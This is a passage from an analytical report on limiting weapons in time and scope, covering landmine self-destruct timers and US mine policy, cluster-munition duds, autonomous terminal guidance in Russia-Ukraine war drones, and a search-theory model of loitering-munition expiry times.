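Most American submunitions in the Gulf War had no self-destruct device. The Pentagon had expected 2 to 4 per cent of them to fail, but its documents put the actual rate for one rocket-delivered type at 10 to 20 per cent. Bomb-disposal staff estimated that 40 per cent of Air Force submunitions failed in one area of soft sand. In the sector where it found the 1,977 mines, the clearance company also found almost 118,000 of these duds. Kuwait was still destroying about 200 cluster munition duds a month in 2002, according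 to Human Rights Watch (2003).

These duds also slowed the American advance. The 1st Cavalry Division's supply route into Kuwait crossed 20 miles (32 km) of ground that American aircraft and rockets had hit. Its tracked vehicles drove through, but the supply lorries could not, and bomb-disposal teams took about five days to clear two lanes. After-action reports recommended adding self-destruct devices to submunitions, and the M85's record suggests that this would have reduced the problem but not solved it.

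In 1990, tests of artillery submunitions found two production lots in which more than 40 per cent were duds. An Army testing document suggested that users could compensate by firing more, which also leaves more duds. To get 100 explosions, a battery has to fire 167 bomblets and leaves 67 duds if 40 per cent fail, compared with 104 bomblets and four duds if 4 per cent fail.

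## The US debate over persistent and non-persistent landmines

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so American administrations have written separate rules for them. Since 1996 those rules have distinguished persistent mines from non-persistent ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves. In effect, the United States has argued for thirty years over whether an expiry time makes an objectionable weapon acceptable. Most of the argument concerns antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them, rather than the larger mines meant for tanks.

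### Six policies in thirty years

In May 1996 President Clinton ordered American forces to stop using persistent, or "dumb", antipersonnel mines, as Garamone (1996) reported in *Clinton Announces Anti-personnel Mine Ban*. The order made an exception for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and did not cover mines with timers. Clinton also called for a worldwide ban, but other governments moved faster. In September 1997 a conference in Oslo adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention. It forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer any antipersonnel mine, including those that self-destruct within four hours.

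Time reported that American negotiators had asked for 19 more years in Korea and an exemption for antipersonnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. The exemption would probably have covered the Gator, which scatters both kinds together. The drafters refused, and Clinton did not sign the treaty.

The Clinton administration still aimed to sign the Ottawa Treaty in 2006 if it had alternatives to antipersonnel mines by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* (1998). The United States never signed. In 2004 George W. Bush's administration chose a narrower goal, finding alternatives to persistent mines, which mines with timers could meet. It promised to use persistent antipersonnel mines only in Korea until 2010 and nowhere after that.

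Later presidents kept that promise but disagreed about mines with timers. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) and, for the last row, a 2025 memorandum from the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself.

| Policy | Persistent antipersonnel mines | Non-persistent antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Korean demilitarised zone only | Anywhere |
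| Bush, 2004 | Korean zone until 2010, then nowhere | Anywhere |
| Obama, 2014 | Nowhere | Korean Peninsula only |
| Trump, 2020 | Nowhere | Anywhere, if a regional commander approves |
| Biden, 2022 | Nowhere | Korean Peninsula only |
| Trump, December 2025 | Nowhere | Anywhere, if a regional commander approves |

Obama and Biden exempted Korea from their landmine restrictions because of the US commitment to defend South Korea, not because of self-destruct timers. A senior official explained in 2022 that South Korea owns the minefields in the Demilitarized Zone, and the Ottawa Convention forbids its members to assist anyone else's use of mines. If the United States joined the treaty, it could not help defend South Korea in the way it had promised.

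Biden's policy also barred exports, but in November 2024 he agreed to send non-persistent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and a second transfer followed in December. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russia was now sending soldiers forward on foot to open the way for vehicles. The mines' timers made the exception easier to defend, although Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines even if they have timers.

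Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 2 December 2025 repeats much of the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) almost word for word. Both require every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates it. But in 2020 the department said it would keep destroying the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles, while the 2025 text has it destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe. The ban on using persistent mines is imposed by orders, so a later secretary could lift it, and some of the mines could now still be in storage.

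Hegseth also ordered a review and a new policy by 2 March 2026. No new policy appears to be public, and FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, still describes the memorandum as current policy.

### The military case

The 2020 and 2025 memoranda both argue that mines delay an enemy, steer him towards ground where the defenders can concentrate their fire, and protect units from being outflanked, all with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. Neither memorandum quantifies any of these benefits.

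A minefield gives defenders more time to fire at an attacker. Suppose enemy tanks advancing at 15 km/h are 4 km from a defended village. They would arrive in 16 minutes if nothing stopped them. If they meet a minefield and their engineers need an hour to clear a lane, the defenders' artillery has an extra hour to fire at nearly stationary vehicles. In 1997 a Pentagon spokesman made this argument about Korea in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, saying that mines would slow an invasion until other weapons could strike it. Mines that nobody is watching achieve much less, because the engineers can work undisturbed.

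In such a fight a four-hour mine may last long enough. An expiry time is a greater disadvantage to the defender when he does not know which day the attack will come, as in Korea, where the two armies have faced each other for over 70 years.

Expiry also has military advantages. A force can counterattack over ground where its own mines have expired, and the enemy has less chance to dig them up and reuse them. A letter in The New York Times (1998) defending American mines listed preventing such reuse as one purpose of the design. Human Rights Watch (1997) quoted Lieutenant General Hank Emerson as recalling that antipersonnel mines had caused "a very high proportion of our casualties in Vietnam". These benefits may explain why no administration since 2004 has asked to use persistent mines again, even when it removed most of the other limits.

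### What officers and auditors concluded

In 1996 Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, and 14 other retired officers asked President Clinton to seek a "total and permanent" international ban on antipersonnel mines, according to The Independent. A year later, 24 retired four-star generals urged him to resist any moratorium on American use of self-destructing mines, Kozaryn (1997) reported in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*.

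An officer could consistently have supported both letters, because the first called for a ban that would also bind America's enemies, while the second opposed a Senate proposal that would have restricted only American forces. The letters are good evidence of what experienced soldiers thought, but the signatories were not reporting the results of a study.

Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) accompanied a report based on 15 volumes of US Army documents about mine warfare in Korea and Vietnam. The campaigners argued that these documents undermined the claim that a ban needed exceptions for Korea and for mines with timers. They had chosen the evidence to support a ban, but the Army's documents were harder for the Pentagon to dismiss than the campaigners themselves.

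In a 2002 report that also covered duds in Kuwait, the GAO concluded that the effect of American mines on the Iraqi army was unknown. American forces had taken more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf and used only about 5 per cent of them, all with timers. Military reports from the war recorded concerns about mobility and about mines killing friendly troops. According to Small Arms Review, these concerns made some commanders reluctant to use mines.

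The lack of evidence does not show that the mines had no effect. American aircraft were also bombing the Iraqi units, and it would have been hard to establish afterwards whether a mine, a bomb or a lack of fuel had stopped a particular column. American ground forces were attacking, whereas the case for mines mainly concerns outnumbered defenders. The war is therefore poor evidence about Korea. But it was the largest combat use of these mines, and a department that calls them a critical capability should have been able to show the auditors what they achieved. The 2020 memorandum mentions a departmental study completed in 2018 but does not give its findings.

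### The price of laying mines again

A defender who needs a minefield for longer than its mines' timers allow has to keep laying new mines. Suppose a brigade wants 1,000 live mines across a valley for 60 days. If it uses 15-day mines, the field starts to thin after 12 days, because American mines begin to self-destruct at 80 per cent of their set time. To keep the field at full strength, the brigade has to lay another 1,000 mines by day 12.

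The last column uses the minimum failure rate for Gator mines in Kuwait, 0.9 per cent. It does not account for mines that the enemy sets off or clears.

| Timer | Field starts to thin after | Layings in 60 days | Mines laid | Left unexploded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 days | 12 days | 5 | 5,000 | 45 |
| 48 hours | 38 hours | 38 | 38,000 | 342 |
| 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 450 | 450,000 | 4,050 |

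To hold the valley for two months, a sensible brigade would choose the longest timer and lay five times as many mines as it would if they were persistent. With timers at the policy's 30-day limit, it would need only three layings. No brigade would use four-hour mines for this, but the last row shows that shorter timers do not always leave fewer unexploded mines. After about 111 layings, the unexploded mines outnumber the persistent mines they replaced, though few of them should still be able to detect a victim.

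Aircraft or guns must also be within reach of the valley each time the mines are laid. A Gator bomb holds up to 94 mines, so laying 1,000 mines takes at least 11 bombs. A force weak enough to depend on mines is probably short of aircraft too, and it may have to send them through enemy air defences every 12 days.

If bad weather delays the second laying until day 14, only about a third of the first mines remain, assuming they explode at an even rate over the last three days. The enemy can hear the explosions, so the defender has to lay the new mines on time or cover the gap with troops.

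Both memoranda let the armed forces buy systems that a commander can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. These systems would avoid most of the re-laying, but they would again depend on a radio link, and neither memorandum specifies whether a minefield should stay armed or switch off if that link is jammed.

### The humanitarian reply

Opponents of the American position argue first that a timer does not change what a mine does before the timer runs out. In a 1996 Senate speech published by govinfo, one opponent objected that no mine is smart if it cannot distinguish a soldier from a five-year-old. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made the same argument about mines timed to last less than a month or only a few days.

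The reply is correct about the days when the mine is live, since a timer does not protect a family that crosses the valley on the third day. But most of the danger from a persistent mine comes later. If nobody clears the valley for 20 years, each of 1,000 persistent mines remains dangerous for 7,300 days. The re-laid field of 15-day mines is live for little more than 60 days, so the timers remove about 99 per cent of the exposure.

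Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria had 1,602 of these casualties, largely because people were returning home after the war. Timers on mines are meant to prevent that kind of harm, although they would not have helped with other leftover explosives. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are still laying mines, had 1,891 casualties. Some of those people would probably have encountered a live mine even if every mine had had a timer.

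A second objection is that some mines may remain active after their set period. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials put the chance of this at 6 in a million for an antipersonnel mine. The department ran far too few proving-ground tests to confirm that figure directly, so officials presumably calculated it by combining the reliability of two devices, assuming they fail independently.

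Even if the claimed rate at which mines stay active is right, it understates the work of clearance. In 2022 the United States had about 3 million antipersonnel mines. If it laid all of them, 18 would still be active at the claimed rate, but about 27,000 would remain unexploded at the rate seen in Kuwait, and clearance teams would have to treat them all as live. The Stimson Center adds that American factories last produced these mines in 1997 and that the effects of age on them are not well known.

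The critics also expect short-lived mines to be used in larger numbers. The 1996 speech warned that aircraft would scatter them by the tens of thousands and repeatedly reseed the same areas. The brigade's fivefold increase supports this concern, as do the Pentagon's decisions in 2020 and 2025 to lift the limit on where its forces may use mines while citing the timers as protection for civilians. An expiry time can therefore reduce the harm from each mine but still lead to more mines in more places.

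### Mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim alleged that American aircraft had dropped explosive packages on the outskirts of Shiraz. Its pictures appeared to show BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, one of the two kinds of mine that the Gator scatters. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported in *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) that one man had died after picking up a mine near his car.

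Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using public images and data, traced some of the pictures to the village of Kafari, about 2 km from the suspected entrance to an underground missile base. It found that the United States was the only participant in the war known to own these mines, and it found no record that Washington had supplied them to Israel. US Central Command refused to say whether it had used them, according to 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens* (2026). The Canadian site could not rule out that Iran had planted copies for propaganda but considered American use more logical.

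Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, was similarly cautious in November. It said American forces "may have used" the mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). If they did, it was the first American use of scatterable anti-tank mines since 1991.

A timer would suit the military purpose well. Mines around the entrance could destroy launchers as they came out and keep heavy equipment from reopening tunnels that bombs had blocked, and the commander would need them only while the base was a threat. But a mine that misses the road to the base by 2 km would not stop launchers, and its timer does not protect villagers who find it before the time runs out. Tasnim compared the mines to food tins, which suggests that residents may not have recognised them.

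The Mine Ban Treaty would not have prevented this even if the United States had joined, because it does not cover anti-tank mines. The 1998 letter in The New York Times criticised the treaty for that omission. The treaty allows anti-tank mines that stay live for decades but bans all antipersonnel mines, however short-lived. American policy is stricter than the treaty on anti-tank mines and looser on antipersonnel mines.

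### Leaving the treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are the first states to have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the security situation near Russia. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty still has 162 members. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

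Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership while it fights, and Landmine Monitor accuses it of making and using antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot withdraw, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The withdrawal rule prevents a government from giving up the limit when it is most tempted to, but it also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave early. The five states left while they were still at peace.

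Former senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the American law against exporting antipersonnel mines, said that Hegseth's decision "invites other nations to do the same", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The decision came too late to explain the European withdrawals, which governments had announced before the memorandum of December 2025. Washington's supply of mines to Ukraine in 2024 came before the withdrawals and may have made them easier, though the threat from Russia is enough to explain them.

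The American experience is only a partial guide for these countries. Polish officials have talked of laying mines along the border, where nobody knows when an attack might come. Keeping a field of 15-day mines at full strength for a year would take 31 layings. Persistent mines would need to be laid only once, but the government would have to keep its own citizens out of the field for as long as the mines remained. It could also store mines with timers and lay them only when an invasion seemed close, but it would need enough warning to do so.

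## Terminal autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so many drones have terminal autonomy, onboard guidance that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target after the link fails. The drone usually controls the attack for under a minute, much less time than a mine's timer allows. Some newer drones reportedly search for targets by themselves, which could extend that time to an hour or more.

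Most drones with such guidance are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones now carry out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

### Why pilots lose contact near the target

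CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment. Larger jammers cover much wider areas.

A jammer near the target has a big advantage over the pilot because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 km from a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as his transmitter, the drone receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. When the drone is 250 m from the truck, it is 39 times as far from the pilot as from the jammer, so the noise it receives is about 1,500 times as strong as his commands.

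The final dive can also break the link without any jamming. Over flat ground, a pilot 10 km away with an antenna near the ground loses contact once the drone drops below about 6 m. A hill or a row of houses in between cuts the link much earlier.

Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, and a truck driving at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 m in that time. If the link fails completely when a drone flying at 100 km/h is 250 m from the truck, the drone needs another nine seconds to cover that distance, and the truck can move 100 m before it arrives.

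Jamming by a pilot's own side makes this worse. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

### Locking on

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was among the most widely used systems. Its targeting function works only if the pilot enters a PIN before each mission. The pilot then flies the drone towards the target area by radio and, if there is jamming, can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming.

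Once the pilot recognises a target on his screen, he activates the lock. Software of this type usually stores the part of the image that contains the target, finds the best match in each new frame and steers towards it. The drone then no longer needs the radio link, but while the link holds, the pilot can still adjust its course, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank. CSIS says that operators can override the autonomous functions, but this is possible only while the radio works.

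A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a similar module. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot selected a moving car driven by an employee. Once the lock was confirmed, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 m. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, and the head of the test team told NPR that humans select the targets.

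Makers disclose little about what their drones do if the software loses track of a target, for instance when a vehicle drives into smoke. The drone could fly on to where it last saw the vehicle and hit whatever is there now, pull up and return control to the pilot if the link still works, or look for the vehicle again. The German company Helsing advertises its HX-2 drone as able to "re-identify" targets without a continuous data connection.

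Letting the software search again for a lost target does the most to weaken the limit on which target is struck, because the software may lock onto a similar truck that the pilot never selected. The 2012 US directive told designers to prevent this mistake.

### How much the pilot delegates

As long as the track holds, the pilot has delegated the attack on one object, over a short distance, for a few seconds, and the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definitions. The pilot delegates more when locking on from farther away. CSIS reports that the distance at which software recognises targets has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. One maker, ZIR, told CSIS that its system could operate autonomously up to 3 km away.

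The table assumes a drone flying at 100 km/h and a person walking at 5 km/h.

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Distance a person can walk | Area of the target in the picture, compared with 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 25 m | Same |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 50 m | One quarter |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 m | One sixteenth |
| 3 km | 108 seconds | 150 m | One thirty-sixth |

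Eighteen seconds leaves little time for a commander to change his mind or for a ceasefire to begin. The drone could still kill someone who walked up to the vehicle after the lock, which a pilot with a working link might have prevented. The loitering munition in the running example flies for four hours, 800 times as long as the drone's 18 seconds.

A longer lock-on distance gives the pilot a worse view when he chooses a target. Without a better camera or more zoom, a vehicle at 2 km fills a sixteenth of the image area that it fills at 500 m. CSIS notes that many FPV drones still use cheap, low-resolution analogue video. As lock-on distance increases, the risk that the pilot picks the wrong vehicle may therefore rise faster than the risk that circumstances change during the flight.

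### Hit rates, numbers and costs

CSIS puts the success rate of attacks at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The figures come from interviews with soldiers who know the conditions and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. CSIS does not present them as the results of a trial comparing similar pilots and targets with and without the software.

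The CSIS figures are not fully consistent. CSIS says that the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the software would only about double their success rate. Success means a hit within a "reasonable radius", and a drone that hits a tank may not destroy it.

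The figures are also old for this war. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a survey of 2024 by the London think tank RUSI, describes both armies as adapting to gain an advantage. A hit rate from that period may be too high if the Russians have since learned to hide from the software, or too low if the software has improved. No newer public study appears to give hit rates from recorded flights.

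The modules would be good value even if their makers had greatly exaggerated the hit rate. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. Suppose the rest of the drone costs $500 and 15 per cent of piloted drones hit their targets. Each hit then costs about $3,300. With a $100 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit costs $800. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 18 per cent.

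Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. She cautioned that the 2024 total might have been much higher. The article calls the plan "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. If half of a fixed number of drones hit three to four times as often, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

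Whether Ukraine reached that goal is unclear. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) cites a serviceman's figure of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026, but no public count shows how many have terminal guidance.

### Keeping the link with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds glass fibre from an onboard spool as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so there is no radio signal for an enemy to jam or for hills to block. The drone therefore stays connected to its operator without needing autonomy.

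*20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The share may differ in Ukraine's other forces, but the figure shows that an army under heavy jamming does not have to give up control of its drones.

The pilot can also call off the attack much later, until about two seconds before impact. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 14 m during his half-second reaction, and then needs perhaps another second and a half to swerve clear of the target. For a drone that locked on at 500 m and then lost its link, the last chance to call off the attack comes 18 seconds before impact. A commander who wants to stop the attack still has to reach the pilot, but the pilot is at a post with a radio or telephone, not 250 m from an enemy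 jammer.

A longer range requires a smaller warhead or a bigger drone, because the drone has to lift the cable too. A coated glass fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre. If a drone can lift 3 kg, 10 km of fibre leaves about 2.3 kg for the warhead, 20 km leaves 1.6 kg and 30 km leaves 0.9 kg, before counting the spool.

The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap in a sharp turn. A drone without onboard guidance then cannot be steered, just like a radio-controlled one that flies into jamming. A designer could fit both the fibre and terminal guidance, so that the software takes over only if the fibre breaks after the pilot has chosen a target.

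### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its radio signal, it could adjust its path, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and explode on impact.

This goes further than following a vehicle that a pilot has marked, because the software may have chosen among the aircraft in the group. It is not publicly known how many drones lost their signal, or whether any hit an aircraft other than the one its operator intended. Under the US definitions, the weapons could still count as semi-autonomous, because a particular group of parked bombers is a specific target group.

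The location also made a wrong choice less serious. Parked aircraft don't move, few civilians walk around a military airfield, and a drone that picked the wrong bomber would still have hit a military target. The same software would be more dangerous over a road, where it might hit a bus.

### The V2U

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as Flash, reported in August 2025 that a reconnaissance version of the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, had appeared on all sectors of the front. According to Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025), he said the drone's developer and manufacturer were unknown.

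The best evidence comes from captured drones. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) lists a small computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, which is powerful enough to analyse video on board. Early examples also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that could have let a pilot steer the drone. In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported that three captured drones in a row had no modem and therefore no communications channel.

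A drone without a modem could not have been recalled after launch, but it did not necessarily choose its own target, because someone could have entered the target's coordinates beforehand. Beskrestnov said that a V2U could patrol a road or railway looking for targets and that V2Us had attacked crowds at markets. The first claim is plausible. The market attacks are harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether those drones had modems, and a human pilot could have chosen the crowds.

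Battery life sets the outer limit on how long Russia's V2U drone can search for a target. According to *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*, the V2U flies at 60 to 100 km/h for up to two hours. If it starts 30 km from its search area and flies there at full speed, it has about an hour and 40 minutes left to search, and it cannot be recalled during that time. Russia may also have built in limits on area or target class, but outsiders do not know how wide any such limits are.

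### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Ukrainian officials blamed a drone with an Nvidia chip. Many outlets then described the deaths as the first caused by a fully autonomous Russian drone.

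According to The Insider, people directed the drone to that petrol station, and it chose its own target there during the final part of its flight. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

The investigators found video cameras on the drones they examined but no antenna for a pilot's commands, according to Meduza (2026). As with the V2U, a missing antenna proves little by itself. The stronger evidence came from an unencrypted computer module. Ukrainian specialists found stored pictures of the terrain on it, along with code for attacking particular objects, including propane tanks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Bondar told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings held up. The specialists work for one side in the war, and no independent laboratory appears to have published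 an examination of the module.

Even if every finding is right, "fully autonomous" may overstate what happened. An operator chose one petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there. The tanks at a single station might count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US definitions. A V2U patrolling a road for an hour would be a much clearer case of autonomy.

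The area limit in Zaporizhzhia was also very tight, yet three civilians died. A smaller area would not have helped them, because the people who launched the drone sent it to a place where civilians buy fuel.

The systems differ in how much people decide before they lose control:

| System | What people choose | What software reportedly chooses | Link near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | One object | Nothing | Cable |
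| FPV drone with terminal guidance | One object | Nothing, unless it loses the track | Often jammed |
| Spiderweb quadcopter | A group of aircraft | Possibly one aircraft in the group | Radio, which could fail |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | One petrol station | A target at the station | None found |
| V2U | Probably a route or area | The target | None in later examples |

### From the last seconds to area search

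Jamming leads designers to let the software take over earlier. If drones lock on at 500 m, a defender can try to extend his jamming from 250 m to 1 km, which takes about 16 times as much power. The drone maker can respond by moving lock-on out to 1.5 km, which roughly triples the time during which nobody can stop the attack. If the jamming covers the whole route, no lock-on distance is long enough, and the drone must either be controlled by cable or be allowed to find its own target.

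A radio link also makes a drone easier to detect, because many Ukrainian detectors work by picking up control signals. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that the radio-silent version of the Molniya is practically invisible to most of them. This is a reason to remove the link even where there is no jamming, but without it the commander cannot recall the drone. A cable would also keep the drone radio-silent, but it limits the drone's range.

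Ukrainian companies have planned for area search since at least 2025. ZIR told CSIS that it was working towards drones that find and attack targets inside a specified zone without communication. The Fourth Law hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. Such drones would need fewer pilots. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to take people out of direct combat.

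The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, defends AI decisions mainly for their speed. He told NPR that machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, so Ukraine would lose if only Russia let AI make decisions. The argument is strong for shooting down an incoming drone, where a few seconds matter, but weaker for attacking a parked fuel truck, which will probably still be there after a person has looked at the picture. Armies want area search largely because it lets drones work where a pilot has no link, which has little to do with speed.

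Evidence that armies are moving toward drones that find, select and attack targets by themselves has grown since March 2025, when CSIS concluded that drones in Ukraine did not typically do so. Russia tested drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia from May to July 2026, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026) reports that in late August Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said his country was paying special attention to modules that find and strike targets by themselves.

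Sputnik is a Russian state agency and Yevkurov had a reason to boast, while Ukrainian officials have a reason to alarm their allies. Their accounts are more believable because both sides describe the same development, but neither has published how often such drones pick the right target.

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Fedorov told The Times that in a test in occupied Crimea, a fully autonomous system hit fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government seems to have checked this. Beskrestnov said in July that both sides were in the early stages of combat testing, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. In September a Russian state outlet quoted him as saying that Russia was ahead and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. The outlet has an interest in publishing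 that claim, but the claim is consistent with what he said in July.

Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten drones with no human oversight or connection had killed Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers*, the drones first flew 3 to 5 km over about ten minutes. If they began searching for targets only after that, the distance worked as a built-in limit that kept them from attacking Ukrainian troops near the launch site. Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, is the only source for the test.

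In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an analyst at the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, assessed that by December 2026 Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and much longer-range Geran drones against Kyiv. Lee added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Russia nevertheless plans to produce more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and wants to fit them with AI.

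## How tight a limit should be

The commander in the running example could have given his munition one hour or eight instead of four. A shorter time prevents some late engagements but also ends some searches before the munition has found anything. The model in this section only illustrates that trade-off. Its numbers and the munition are invented, but its description of searching comes from an established theory.

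### The search formula

Search theory began in the Second World War, when the US Navy had too few ships and aircraft to look everywhere for enemy submarines. Bernard Koopman derived its basic formula in a confidential 1946 report and reworked parts of the report for publication in *The Theory of Search* (1957).

The formula relies on the sweep width, which is the width of the strip in which a perfect sensor would find as many objects as the real one does. The munition's camera sees a strip 2 km wide. If trees, dust and camouflage hide three vehicles in four on any one pass, its sweep width is 0.5 km. The search rate is then:

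m = speed × sweep width ÷ area = 100 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.5 an hour

The derivation in the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* cuts the flight path into many short pieces and scatters them over the area at random. Each piece has a small chance of crossing the target. Multiplying together the chances that each piece misses gives the chance that the whole search fails. If one armoured vehicle is in the box and the munition attacks it on sight, the chance of an attack by time T is:

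1 − exp(−mT)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. After two hours the munition has swept a total of 100 square kilometres, equal to the area of the box, but it has covered some ground twice and some not at all, so its chance of having found the vehicle is 63 per cent.

A munition with a perfect sensor flying parallel lines would be certain to find a stationary vehicle in those two hours. Parallel lines help much less when the camera sees a wide strip but misses most of what is in it. For such a sensor, the U.S. Coast Guard calculates a 68 per cent chance of detection where the random search formula gives 63 per cent, and 90 per cent where it gives 86. The random formula therefore slightly underestimates this munition's chance of finding the vehicle.

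It is also an idealisation. Shubert (1975) showed in *Modeling a Random Search* that one of Koopman's assumptions cannot hold for a real aircraft, because it lets the searcher jump instantly between distant places. In Shubert's replacement, which he worked out only for a search along a line, the chance of success rises faster at the start. If that were true of the munition, short limits would reduce its chance of success by less than the figures below suggest.

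### Adding a change of mind

Suppose the commander withdraws authority at a rate w of 0.02 an hour, or once in 50 hours on average, and the munition cannot hear him. An attack is late if the withdrawal comes first and the munition then finds the vehicle before its time runs out. The chance of that is:

w ÷ (w + m) × (1 − exp(−(w + m)T)) − exp(−mT) × (1 − exp(−wT))

The first term is the chance that the withdrawal comes before both the attack and the expiry time. The second term subtracts the cases in which the munition then finds nothing. For a four-hour search, the chance of an attack after the withdrawal is 3.37 per cent minus 1.04 per cent, or 2.33 per cent.

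In the table, a wanted attack is one made while the authority still stands. The last column compares each row with the row above it, and the first row with no search.

| Expiry time | Any attack | Late attack | Wanted attack | Extra wanted attacks for each extra late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39.3% | 0.36% | 39.0% | 109 |
| 2 hours | 63.2% | 1.04% | 62.2% | 34 |
| 4 hours | 86.5% | 2.33% | 84.1% | 17 |
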